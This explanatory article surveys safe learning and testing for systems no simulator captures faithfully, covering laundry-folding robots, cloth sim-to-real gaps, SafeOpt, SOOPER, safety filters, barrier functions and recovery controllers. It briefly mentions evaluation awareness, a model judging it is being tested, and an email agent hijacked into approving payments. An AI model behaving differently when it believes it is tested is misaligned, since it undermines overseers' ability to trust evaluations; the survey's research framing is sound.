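# Safe learning and testing for systems that no simulator can capture faithfully

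## Why can some systems not be simulated faithfully, and what problem does that create?

Many machines now learn their behaviour from experience instead of following rules written by a programmer. The safest place to gain that experience is a simulator, a program that predicts how a system would respond to a machine's actions, so that the machine can practise or be tested without touching the real system. A chess simulator is exact because the rules fully define the game. Other systems, such as wet cloth, a chemical plant with old valves, a junction full of impatient drivers or the open internet, are hard to simulate faithfully. Researchers in safe learning study how engineers can train and test machines for such systems without doing unacceptable harm.

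### A robot that folds laundry and a program that answers email

A two-armed robot that folds laundry is an agent, meaning anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In *ALOE* (2026), a paper on training robot policies, the laundry robot observes pictures from a camera on its head and one on each wrist, plus 32 readings from its own body. Each action is a list of 14 numbers.

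Training also needs a reward, a number that scores what happened. The robot in *ALOE* receives a penalty if a gripper closes on nothing or picks up several layers at once, if the robot keeps shaking the garment or starts to fold before flattening it, if it hits the table, or if it runs out of time. Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a policy by trial and error to increase such a reward. If an attempt lasts n steps and the steps earn rewards r₁ to rₙ, training searches for the policy π with the highest expected total:

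J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ]

The E stands for an average over everything that varies between attempts: which garment it is, how it landed in the basket, and how the fabric slipped. The formula does not specify where the attempts take place, and the average is generally different on a real robot than in a simulator. Researchers call this difference in a policy's performance the sim-to-real gap.

A software agent that uses a language model to handle a company's email poses a similar simulation problem to the robot. It observes messages and can reply to, forward or delete them, book meetings and approve invoices. The company can easily copy its mail server, but it can't copy the customers, suppliers and fraudsters who write to it.

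Some robots already fold laundry well. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that the French startup Gobano Robotics counted a 99.5% success rate over an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, at 68% of a human worker's throughput. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that Memo, a home robot from the American company Sunday, went into 20 homes in autumn 2026, where it did 121 folding jobs and handled 1,860 garments, with no remote control for 99.8% of the working time. Both sets of figures come from the companies. Training such a robot safely, and knowing when it is safe, are harder problems when the simulator it practices in is inaccurate.

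### Where simulators go wrong

Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid box, but a shirt needs many more because every part of it can move separately and the fabric constantly touches itself. A typical cloth simulator divides the garment into a mesh of small triangles and computes the forces between them. *Real Garment Benchmark (RGBench)* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by having two robot arms lift, fling and fold real garments in front of a depth camera, then repeating the same movements in simulation. The researchers measured stretch and bending stiffness with laboratory instruments, but they had to fit friction and damping on one representative garment and apply those values to all the others. Errors grew when they simulated the robot's grippers as well as the cloth, because the fabric could then slip, and in one widely used simulator the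 grippers passed through it. Errors were also larger for thicker and longer garments. The researchers left wet cloth, which a laundry robot would need to handle, to future work.

Fast motion also makes cloth harder to simulate. *Benchmarking the Sim-to-Real Gap in Cloth Manipulation* (Blanco-Mulero, Barbany and colleagues, 2023) tuned four simulators to fit recordings of three real rags, then compared each simulator with those recordings. All four did well when the robots slowly lowered a rag and dragged it across a table, but none precisely matched a fast fling. The remaining errors were generally at least as large as the difference between the real chequered rag and the real linen one. Such errors may be why some researchers test only in simulation. *ClothDojo* (2026) generated nearly 8,000 successful simulated runs of flattening and folding garments but tried none of the resulting policies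 on a real robot. It describes the calibration that reliable transfer would need as "a substantial research problem in its own right".

Even a fully calibrated simulator would match the real system only on the day of the measurement. Gripper pads wear smooth, gears loosen, and a towel changes over fifty washes. 周 reports that Memo had no hardware failures during its stay in the 20 homes, but a few weeks is a short time to look for wear. An inbox changes faster than a gearbox, for example when a supplier changes its invoice format or the only colleague who knew about the Danish account leaves.

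Small errors also grow the further ahead a simulator predicts, because it predicts a long movement as a chain of short steps, each starting from the predicted result of the one before. If a simulated sleeve is one centimetre out of place, the simulated gripper may catch two layers of fabric where the real one would catch one, and from then on the two robots are doing different tasks. Real cloth also varies. In experiments by Blanco-Mulero and colleagues, robots repeated an identical movement, but the cloth touched the table at slightly different moments. Even a perfect simulator could therefore predict only a range of outcomes.

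People are also hard to simulate, because they react to what the agent does. A child tugs at the shirt, sees the robot start again, and tugs harder. A recording of the child's past behaviour is of little help, because the next tug depends on what the robot does. The email agent has the same problem with every message. An archive of old mail shows how customers answered human staff, but not how they would answer a machine that replies within four seconds at any hour.

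An adversary searches for inputs on which the policy fails. If the email agent approves invoices below €500 without asking anybody, a fraudster who notices will send invoices for €490. A simulator can include last year's frauds, but the next ones will depend on the defences the company builds in response.

Finally, some environments are open-ended, because nobody can list everything they contain. In *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University contrasts a production line, where parts can arrive in predictable positions, with a family home, where clothes, toys and furniture keep moving and people and pets add to the disorder. Email is also open-ended, because a message can link to any page on the web. A simulator includes only what its developers think to put in, so it may leave out the object that causes harm.

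Better instruments and faster computers will reduce the errors in simulated friction, and regular recalibration can correct for wear. These measures do little about the child, the fraudster or the unlisted object, because the simulator lacks a model of how someone else will behave, or its author lacks the necessary knowledge.

### Good enough for what?

Fidelity is how closely a simulator's responses match those of the real system in the ways that affect the agent's behaviour. Those ways depend on the task, so no single number measures fidelity for every use. Hu and colleagues report two measures, both based on the distance from each point the camera recorded on the real garment to the nearest point on the simulated one. The Chamfer distance is the average of these distances, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest. For folding a hoodie, their own simulator had a slightly smaller average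 error than the older PyBullet (0.0225 against 0.0240) but a much larger worst error (0.1493 against 0.0952). Their simulator is therefore more faithful for the general shape of the folded hoodie, while PyBullet is more faithful if the concern is one stray sleeve in the path of a gripper.

Whether a simulator is faithful enough also depends on what an engineer wants to learn from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that policy A folds 90% of real shirts correctly and policy B 80%, while the simulator predicts 70% and 55%. Both predictions are far too low, but their order is right, which is enough for an engineer who only has to choose between A and B. Now suppose that once in 10,000 shirts policy A catches a drawstring and drags a lamp off the table, and that the simulator contains no drawstrings. Even a million simulated runs will put the rate of these accidents at zero, because extra runs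 reduce only random error and can't correct for the missing drawstrings.

Ranking A and B requires only that J(A) − J(B) have the same sign in the simulator as in reality. But estimating a failure probability p requires the simulator's error to be small compared with p, which is tiny for the failures people worry about most.

### Doyle's catch

Alderson and Doyle (2010) warned in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* that modern simulation and prototyping tools let engineers "demonstrate almost anything" without much trouble, as long as they keep the conditions ideal enough. The safety researcher David Woods later used the name "Doyle's catch" for the problem that a system can be easy to demonstrate but hard to make robust enough for the real world.

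Alderson and Doyle call a property of a system robust if it stays the same under a stated set of perturbations. "The robot is robust" is therefore incomplete, because it names neither the property nor the perturbations. They argue that making something work under ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to make it robust, and that the added complexity brings its own weaknesses. The Ariane 5 rocket carried a backup flight computer in case the main one broke, but the backup gave no protection against a bug that both computers shared. On the rocket's first flight, a fault in code left over from Ariane 4 crashed the backup shortly after launch and the main computer moments later. Automatic controls can also become a severe weakness if someone hijacks them, as could happen with an email agent that has the power to approve payments.

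*ACT-2 Preview* (2026), from the company Sunday, gives unusually clear evidence that a robot can fold laundry well where it was trained and badly elsewhere. Sunday gave several versions of its model the same final training, after first training them on different amounts of general data. The version with no general data succeeded in 96% of folds in the environments used for final training, but only 14% elsewhere. The version with all of the general data succeeded in 100% in both. A video filmed only in the training environments would have made these two versions look almost equally skilled. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, but the first version's 82-point drop is too large to plausibly be chance.

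Sunday itself calls demos a poor measure of progress and says that some failures appear only after a policy has run repeatedly in the real world. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), which describes a robot model that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles boxes, says that with human demonstrations alone it is not hard to get a robot to succeed half of the time, but very hard to get it to succeed every time.

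### The dilemma

If a simulator is wrong, the obvious remedy is to collect data from the real system. But the most valuable data concern dangerous situations, and the direct way to get them is to enter those situations. A robot that must learn to stop before it pinches a finger needs some experience of fingers close to the gripper. An email agent could learn to recognise fraudulent invoices by paying every invoice and finding out afterwards which were fraudulent. Yang (2023) states in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that unsafe trial and error is unacceptable in many safety-critical problems, and that many real-world problems have no simulator of sufficient fidelity.

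Actions in the real world also have lasting consequences. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failed attempt can damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue. A simulation can be reset instantly, but in the laundry task of *ALOE*, a person resets the scene between attempts. Some consequences cannot be undone at all, such as a customer having read the wrong attachment.

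The shortage of data on dangerous events also limits simulators, because engineers need recordings of violent or unusual events to calibrate a simulator for them. Simulators therefore tend to be least reliable in the situations where people would most like to use them instead of the real system.

### Three questions about safety

People discussing "safe" learning often conflate three questions that have separate answers. Training produces a series of policies π₁, …, πₖ, and people deploy only the last. Here h(π) is the chance that policy π causes a specified harm during one job.

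Safety while learning concerns the harm that all the policies up to πₖ do on the real system during practice. Safety of the finished policy concerns only h(πₖ). Evidence that the finished policy is safe concerns what there is good reason to believe about h(πₖ), which nobody can observe directly.

A robot that practises only in a simulator hurts no one while it learns, but it may still be dangerous when it leaves the simulator. A robot that practises beside a supervisor with a stop button may have a clean record partly because the supervisor stepped in. Even when a policy is safe, its makers may have no way to show it. A robot that injured someone at random once in every 10,000 garments would have an 83% chance of getting through the 1,860 garments in Memo's trial without injuring anyone, so the trial is weak evidence about injuries, though it is decent evidence about folding. Tests of software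 agents have a further weakness called evaluation awareness, which is a model's judgement, right or wrong, that it is in a test and not in real use.

Engineers have three main ways to deal with the dilemma, which they often combine. In cautious exploration, the agent practises on the real system within limits meant to keep every trial acceptably safe. With human demonstrations, the policy first learns from recordings of people doing the job, so that its first attempts are already close to behaviour that works. In partial simulation, engineers train or test the policy in a simulator known to be wrong in places, and try to allow for the errors.

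## Can an agent explore a real system without breaking its safety limits?

Whether cautious exploration can work depends on what people know about the real system before the first trial.

### Why some knowledge has to come first

Suppose an agent has two buttons and has never pressed either. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent can't tell which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might be the best one available or a disaster, so the agent can't safely ignore it or try it. Better statistics don't help, because the agent can only get data about a button by pressing it.

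In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents guaranteed to eventually approach the best possible performance in any environment that a computer could simulate. They proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. Roughly, to meet the guarantee, the agent must keep trying actions that might turn out better, and in a dangerous world one of them is eventually fatal.

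Plaut and colleagues sort the solutions into three groups. Researchers can assume that the agent can recover from every error, give it prior knowledge, or let it ask for help. Most learning theory assumes that the agent can always recover, which suits a board game better than a car, because driving well after a crash doesn't make up for it.

When harm is irreversible, the total risk over all steps has to stay small, because a method can look safe on average and still lead to disaster. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1/2 on the first step, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third, and so on. Over 999 steps the average chance per step is only 0.65%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the steps continue. But the chance of having avoided disaster through all 999 steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 999/1000, or one in a thousand.

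Prior knowledge takes several forms, and most methods combine them. One is smoothness, the assumption that similar actions have similar results, with a stated limit on how fast the results can change. Another is a known safe start, such as a controller setting that has run for years without trouble. A third is a rough model of the system with a bound on its error. The fourth is a backup policy, a cautious policy that people trust to keep the system safe when the learning policy leads it into difficulty. Each of these links untried actions to something already known, and any safety guarantee depends on how reliable that link is.

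### Budgets and hard limits

Someone also has to state the limit. Much of the research uses a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process is a description of a task in which the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance. The constrained version adds a cost, a second number alongside the reward, which scores harm at each step, and a budget d for the expected total:

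maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ], subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ] ≤ d

The laundry robot in *ALOE* loses reward when it hits the table, but a policy that folds fast enough can make up for the loss. A CMDP totals collisions separately from reward and limits them, so folding faster doesn't permit more of them. Many papers also discount future rewards and costs, multiplying those t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as one now.

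For safe exploration the constraint must hold for every policy that runs on the real system during training, not only for the last one.

The constraint limits only the average cost, so it permits rare but very large costs. Suppose the limit d is 10. One policy causes a cost of 8 on every job, while another causes none on 99 jobs out of 100 and a cost of 800 on the hundredth. Both average 8, so both satisfy the constraint. A limit that must hold at every moment, such as "the gripper never presses with more than 20 newtons", could allow the first policy and rule out the second.

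Setting d to zero would ban any entry into the danger zone, but an expected cost of exactly zero is usually impossible under the assumptions of the proofs below. They assume that random disturbances follow a bell curve, which has no largest value, so there is always some chance that a disturbance will push the system into the danger zone.

### Growing a safe set

The simplest kind of safe exploration involves no sequence of states. An engineer picks a setting, runs the machine for a while, records how safe the run was, and picks another. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced an algorithm for this called SafeOpt. It starts with at least one setting known to be safe and tries only settings it can certify as safe from the results so far.

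Suppose an engineer is tuning how strongly a robot arm corrects errors in its position. The arm sags if the correction is too weak and shakes if it is too strong. Let q be the safety margin in centimetres, defined as the largest permitted deviation minus the largest that occurred. The arm is within its limit if q is at least 0.

At setting 1.0, the engineer measures a margin of q = 0.6 with an error of at most 0.1, so the true margin is at least 0.5. The engineer also assumes that q changes by at most 1 per unit of the setting. Raising the setting by 0.5 would therefore reduce the margin to zero at worst, so every setting up to 1.5 is certified. The engineer then tries 1.5 and measures 0.8, so the true margin there is at least 0.7, which extends the certified range to 2.2.

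Now suppose the slope can really be as steep as 2. A margin of 0.5 at setting 1.0 could then have shrunk to 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5 at setting 1.5, so the first step could have broken the limit. Only settings up to 1.25 were guaranteed to be safe. The readings at 1.0 and 1.5 show that the margin did not fall much between those settings, but it could still drop steeply just beyond 1.5. Measurements that could have disproved the assumed slope therefore don't confirm it for settings that nobody has tried.

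SafeOpt replaces the fixed measurement error with a statistical one. It fits a Gaussian process, which draws a smooth curve through noisy data and gives a best estimate μ and an uncertainty σ at each setting. The pessimistic value is μ − bσ, where the multiplier b sets the degree of caution. Within the certified set, SafeOpt considers the settings that might be the best and those that might enlarge the set if they turn out well, and tries the one with the largest uncertainty σ.

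Sui and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SafeOpt tries only safe settings and eventually finds one close to the best it can safely reach. However, if better settings lie on the far side of an unsafe stretch, no method that relies on small certified steps will find them.

Tests of SafeOpt used film ratings and records of 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad electrode setting can be painful. An ordinary optimiser soon made unsafe choices, while SafeOpt very rarely did and still covered much of the reachable range. Other researchers have since used it on hardware. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies it to the controllers of drones, starting from one set of parameters known to be safe.

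The proof holds only with the right value of b. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the proven value of b with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, and so lost the guarantee. In simulated experiments, the true function went outside bounds set by rules of thumb, even in fairly benign cases.

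Restoring the proper multiplier solves only part of the problem, because the multiplier depends on a number B that bounds how complicated the unknown function can be (its norm in a space of functions). *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) argues that engineers have no reliable way to derive B from what they know about a machine, and reports that a wrong value leads to significant safety violations. Its alternative, LoSBO, certifies settings by the rule in the worked example, using only a maximum slope and a maximum measurement error. A maximum slope is easier for an engineer to justify than B. The paper suggests obtaining it from physics or a high-fidelity simulator, but the systems that most need safe exploration have no such simulator.

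### SOOPER: exploring with a way back

SafeOpt works when there are only a handful of settings to adjust. A policy that steers a car from moment to moment may be a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers, which is far too many to compute a map of safe and unsafe combinations. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, January 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that doesn't need this map. It starts with a backup policy and lets a learning policy depart from it only while enough of the safety budget is left to return.

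SOOPER first needs a picture of what it does not know. The true system moves from a state s and an action a to a next state f(s, a), plus random noise, and f is unknown. From all the data so far, SOOPER learns a best prediction μ(s, a) and an uncertainty σ(s, a). The set of plausible models contains every function f̃ that stays within a band around the prediction:

|f̃(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ βσ(s, a) for all s and a

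The multiplier β plays the same role as b in SafeOpt. As data accumulate, the band narrows and models drop out of the set.

SOOPER then estimates how much harm could happen if the agent took one proposed action before handing control to the backup policy. Finding the expected cost under the worst plausible model would take too much computation, so SOOPER uses the best prediction and adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step. The pessimistic cost Q is the expected discounted total of c + λ|σ|, where |σ| is the overall size of the uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a large enough λ, Q is at least as high as the expected cost under the worst plausible model.

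The switching rule compares this estimate with the budget. Before each step t, SOOPER adds up the discounted cost so far and the discounted value of Q for the action that the learning policy proposes:

- if cost so far + γᵗQ < d, the agent takes the proposed action;
- otherwise, the agent takes the backup policy's action.

Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 10 and the run has accumulated a cost of 4 so far. If the pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost is 5, the total is 9 and the agent continues. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11, which exceeds the budget, so the backup policy takes over.

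The total of 11 includes an estimate of 7 for taking the proposed action first, so it does not mean that the run has already gone over budget. One step earlier, the check had confirmed that the agent could take that step's action and then hand over to the backup policy within the budget, in expectation. The proof repeats this argument, so each permitted step leaves room for the backup policy at the next one. Safety filters also replace dangerous actions, but many do not help the agent learn a better policy.

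SOOPER trains the learning policy inside its learned model, where crashes do no damage. A simulated run ends when the switching rule would hand control to the backup policy. The agent then receives, as its final reward, a pessimistic estimate of the backup policy's future reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that handing over now is worth 20 and a safe route past the obstacle is worth 50. Training will favour the safe route. If the only way past the obstacle is too risky, training will favour handing over.

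This turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one that standard RL methods can solve. SOOPER also adds a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, both to find better behaviour and to reduce the uncertainty that makes Q so pessimistic. After each real run, SOOPER updates the model, recomputes the pessimistic cost and retrains the policy.

Wendl and colleagues prove two theorems about this procedure, under the same conditions:

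- The noise follows a bell curve and is independent from step to step.
- The system, the reward, the cost and the model's uncertainty all change at limited rates, with known constants.
- The complexity of the unknown system stays below a known bound B, as in SafeOpt.
- The backup policy meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. With high probability, its expected future cost is also no higher than that of the best safe policy, from every state.
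- The set of plausible models is well calibrated, meaning that with high probability it contains the true system throughout.

The first theorem guarantees safety during learning with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ and safety means that the expected cost stays within d in every episode.

The second bounds the regret, which is the reward lost over N episodes compared with always running the best safe policy. The bound is of order Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the system. If Γ hardly grows, the average loss per episode shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so 100 times as many episodes cut it to a tenth. But because Γ is raised to the power 7/2, the bound is informative only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N, which holds for very smooth systems but may fail for rough ones.

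### Benchmarks and a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid, a pole balanced on a cart, and a robot that must reach a goal without hitting vases. They trained each backup policy in an altered version of the task, for example with a different pole length, then let SOOPER learn in the original. Across five repeats with different random seeds, SOOPER met the cost limit throughout learning on all five tasks. On each task, it also matched or beat the final reward of every other method that stayed within the limit.

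In further tests, the researchers removed the rule that ends simulated runs at a handover, and the learning policy kept incurring high costs and needing rescue. When they replaced the trained backup policy with a simple one that brakes, the robot stayed within its limit but learned more slowly. They also disturbed the actions with noise that did not follow a bell curve, by up to a quarter of the maximum action, and the limit still held. This suggests that the first condition is less critical than the proof implies.

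The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller acted 60 times a second, with delays in the steering and the position measurements. The backup policy came from a simulator based on simple physics. Touching a tyre incurred a penalty equal to the car's kinetic energy, so faster crashes counted for more, and leaving the arena added a further penalty. In five repeats of the training, SOOPER roughly doubled the backup policy's reward and met the constraint on these penalties throughout. It also improved safely on a backup policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, with no further simulation.

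This is good evidence that the method can work on a real machine with an imperfect simulator, but weaker evidence about rare accidents. The reported costs are averages over five repeats and the limit is on expected cost, so the car could occasionally collide hard without the average exceeding the limit. The car is also small, and its arena contained a few fixed obstacles and no people.

### Where the guarantee can fail

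Calibration is the condition most likely to fail unnoticed. In the experiments, SOOPER's uncertainty came from an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same data, whose disagreement served as σ. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in practice, but the networks can agree and all be wrong. In the example of the shirt whose drawstring catches a lamp, if none of the data contains a drawstring, every network may predict that the lamp stays where it is. The disagreement is then close to zero, the penalty disappears, and the "pessimistic" cost is an underestimate. Fiedler and colleagues' complaint about SafeOpt also applies here, because the theorem covers a carefully constructed band while the experiments use a practical substitute.

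The backup policy is another weak point because the proof requires it to be safe from every state, including states that only the learning policy would enter. A policy that drives slowly around tyres may be unable to recover from a skid. When the policy comes from a simulator, the theory also requires a bound on the simulator's error for every state and action. An engineer might be able to defend such a bound for a race car, but nobody knows what it should be for wet cloth or a child tugging at a shirt. Training cautiously in an inaccurate simulator can help, but it doesn't provide the bound.

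For some jobs, a safe backup action is easy to find. An email agent can leave a message unsent and pass it to a person, which causes a delay but rarely any serious harm. A robot carrying hot soup has no equally harmless option, because stopping abruptly may spill the soup.

The theorems also assume that training is split into episodes and that somebody returns the system to a starting state after each one. A researcher can pick up a toy car and put it back on the starting line, but many real systems can't be reset this way.

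Finally, the limit d applies to each episode separately, so the total risk grows with the number of episodes. Suppose the only cost is a serious accident, which counts as 1, and d is 0.001. Each episode then has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident. If the risk is that high in each of 1,000 independent episodes, the chance of having no accident is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, even though the algorithm stays within its limit in every episode. Anyone who uses such a method for severe harms therefore has to choose d based on the total risk over the whole training period.

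### Other ways to be pessimistic

SOOPER grew out of *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025), an earlier algorithm by an overlapping group. ActSafe extends the idea of a growing safe set from settings to whole policies. It starts with policies already known to be safe. In the first phase, it ignores the task and runs the safe policy from which it should learn most about the system. As the model improves, more policies pass the worst-case test and join the set. In the second phase, ActSafe looks for the most rewarding policy in the enlarged set.

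Under assumptions much like SOOPER's, As and colleagues prove that ActSafe is safe in every episode and nearly optimal among the policies it can reach. However, the number of first-phase episodes in the theorem grows at least with the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64. The agent may also perform its task poorly throughout that phase. SOOPER's combined objective is meant to avoid this poor performance, and its second theorem accounts for the reward lost during learning.

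With Gaussian process models on two simple simulated tasks, ActSafe committed no safety violations over ten episodes, while a version without the pessimism broke the limits. The camera-based tests did not count violations during the first 200,000 steps of data collection, because a freshly initialised neural network cannot yet predict what is dangerous. After that, ActSafe violated the limits much less than the methods it was compared with, but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. The warm-up was under 5% of the data, and As and colleagues compare it to a supervised period in a controlled setting. On a real machine, however, those 200,000 steps would need the most protection.

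Vignola, Lee and colleagues take another approach to the worst case in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They randomly draw several complete models from those that seem possible and require the policy to stay within the budget in every one, with a small extra margin. If one of the sampled models is close enough to the true system, the policy is safe in the true system too. They argue that this avoids the excessive caution that a penalty like SOOPER's can introduce.

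The difficulty is how many samples this takes. The number M in their proof satisfies

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−k(B²/2 + φ)))

where k is the number of quantities that describe the state, and φ rises as the required closeness gets stricter. Take the modest, invented values k = 4, B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.05. The formula then asks for about 1.5 billion models. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples work in practice, which once again leaves the working version outside the proof.

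The policy maximises reward subject to a minimum amount of expected learning per episode, which is tidier than adding a bonus for exploration. If the most rewarding safe policy already meets this minimum, the requirement has no effect. Training stops when no safe policy can meet the minimum, because there is then little left to learn.

They too tested their method on a race car at 60 Hz, starting from recorded real driving. In three repeats it improved on the initial policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that relied on the average cost estimate had higher costs. That comparison supports the idea behind all these methods, that an agent should plan for the worst plausible model rather than the most likely one. But the result is only partly independent of the first hardware study, since both come from ETH Zurich and use the same kind of small car. Both groups name the same unsolved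 problems: training without resets, and limits that hold in each state instead of on average.

### When nothing can be reset

There is some theory for an agent that cannot start over after a catastrophe, and it relies on the agent asking for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give the agent a mentor who, when asked, shows what to do in the present situation. They prove that, in the worst case, the agent must still either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one.

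The result improves if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn and if advice carries over between similar situations. The second condition is again smoothness, meaning that the closer two situations are, the less an agent risks by reusing the mentor's answer. The agent acts alone in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. Under these conditions, both its rate of asking and its total extra risk compared with the mentor approach zero over time.

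Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Their agent starts with no knowledge of the environment and is never reset, yet it approaches the mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often. The guaranteed improvement is extremely slow when situations are complicated. If describing a situation takes n numbers, their bound on the average shortfall from the mentor's performance shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. With ten numbers, halving the bound takes about four million (2²²) times as many steps. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers, so a practical agent would need a much more compact way to judge which situations are alike.

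## How are dangerous actions blocked while a controller learns on a working machine?

Engineers who run working machines often leave the learning algorithm unchanged and add a safety filter, which checks each proposed action before the machine carries it out. SOOPER's switching rule does a related job, but it compares an expected total cost with a budget, while a filter usually enforces a limit at every step.

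Suppose the policy proposes an action p. The filter contains a model of the machine and a description of the permitted states, and it uses them to predict where p would lead. If the result is permitted, the machine carries out p. If not, the filter searches for the nearest action that passes:

minimise |a − p|² over all actions a whose predicted result is safe

Taking the nearest action leaves the learner as much freedom as the limit allows. Defining "safe" is the difficult part, because a harmless next state isn't enough. A cart one centimetre from a wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second hasn't hit the wall yet, but it will. The filter has to keep the machine in states from which it can stay safe.

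### A cart approaching a wall

A control barrier function turns this requirement into an inequality. The engineer chooses a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter permits an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is how fast h changes under that action, and α is a positive number that the engineer picks. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. On the edge, it may not fall at all.

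For the cart, let h be the distance to the wall in metres, and let v be the speed the policy commands towards it. Then dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 2 per second, a cart half a metre from the wall may move at no more than 1 metre per second, so a command of 1.5 metres per second is reduced to 1. At 0.1 metres, the limit is 0.2 metres per second. Even if the cart always moves at the limit, the distance shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t) and never reaches zero.

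This argument applies to a filter that acts continuously, but real controllers work in steps. If this filter checked only once a second, a cart with half a metre left could travel at 1 metre per second for the whole second and cover twice the available distance. The step length times α must be no more than 1, so here the filter has to act at least twice a second. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) describes the same problem in ATACOM, a method that restricts a robot's movements to directions along which its constraints still hold. In simulated air hockey, its constraint violations were small but not zero because the controller worked in discrete steps.

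The argument also holds only if the cart can change speed instantly. A heavy cart needs a stopping distance of v²/(2b), where b is its maximum deceleration, so a better choice of h is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. If the engineer believes that b is 2 metres per second squared, a cart moving at 2 metres per second should need one metre to stop, and with a large α the filter lets it keep that speed until the wall is about a metre away. If the floor is wet and b is really 1, the cart needs two metres. It hits the wall at about 1.4 metres per second, although it passed every check on the way. A smaller α would have slowed the cart earlier and left some room for the error, but it would also make the cart slower on dry floors.

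### Shields, and limits that nobody wrote down

Machines with switches and operating modes suit a different kind of filter, called a shield. Engineers build it from logical rules such as "never close the outlet while the heater is on". Before the machine starts, a program searches a finite model of the machine and its surroundings for every state from which no choice of actions can guarantee that the rule holds. The shield then blocks any action that might lead to one of those states. The model must be small enough to search and must include everything the surroundings might do.

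*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) illustrates why such a rule has to look ahead. The team worked on chillers, which cool water for air conditioning in large buildings. To protect the equipment, a chiller must not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Switching one off is harmless at that moment, but if the building warms up an hour later, the controller can't switch it back on. The controller should therefore switch a chiller off only if the others will be enough for the next two hours. The learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team used handwritten rules to set the number of chillers instead.

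The full list of limits had 59 entries for actions and 24 for later sensor readings. The building managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but they found it very hard to list every limit in advance because they had never needed to. A filter enforces only the limits on the list, so if nobody writes down that a certain pump must not run dry, the filter won't stop the learner from running it dry.

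Extra limits can also conflict, and at some steps they left no permitted action. An opponent can produce the same result. Robohub points out that ATACOM can keep a prey animal away from each predator at every step while the predators, working together, gradually trap it. A filter therefore needs a plan for when no action is permitted.

### Recovery controllers and the legged robot

A barrier function is hard to write for a legged robot that is losing its balance. A recovery controller, a kind of backup policy, avoids some of that work. The designer marks out a region of states close to danger and trains the recovery controller to bring the robot out of it, often over many steps.

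*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes how a team at Google used this method on a real four-legged robot. The robot had to learn to walk using less energy, walk with its left and right feet close together, and balance on two diagonal legs. The recovery policy took over when a fall seemed likely, for instance when the body was too low or tilted too far. The team first defined these states using a theory of where the feet can land and still allow a recovery, then adjusted the definition on the real robot. An approximate model of the robot's movement predicted when the learner could safely resume control.

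The robot never fell while learning the two walking tasks, but it fell four times while learning to balance on two legs, a task its policy had already trained on in simulation. In the energy-saving task, use of the recovery policy dropped from 20% to almost zero as the learner improved. In the balancing task it dropped only from 82.5% to 67.5%, so the robot still depended heavily on the recovery policy. The team left uncertainty about the surroundings out of their theory and tuned parts of the switching rule by hand.

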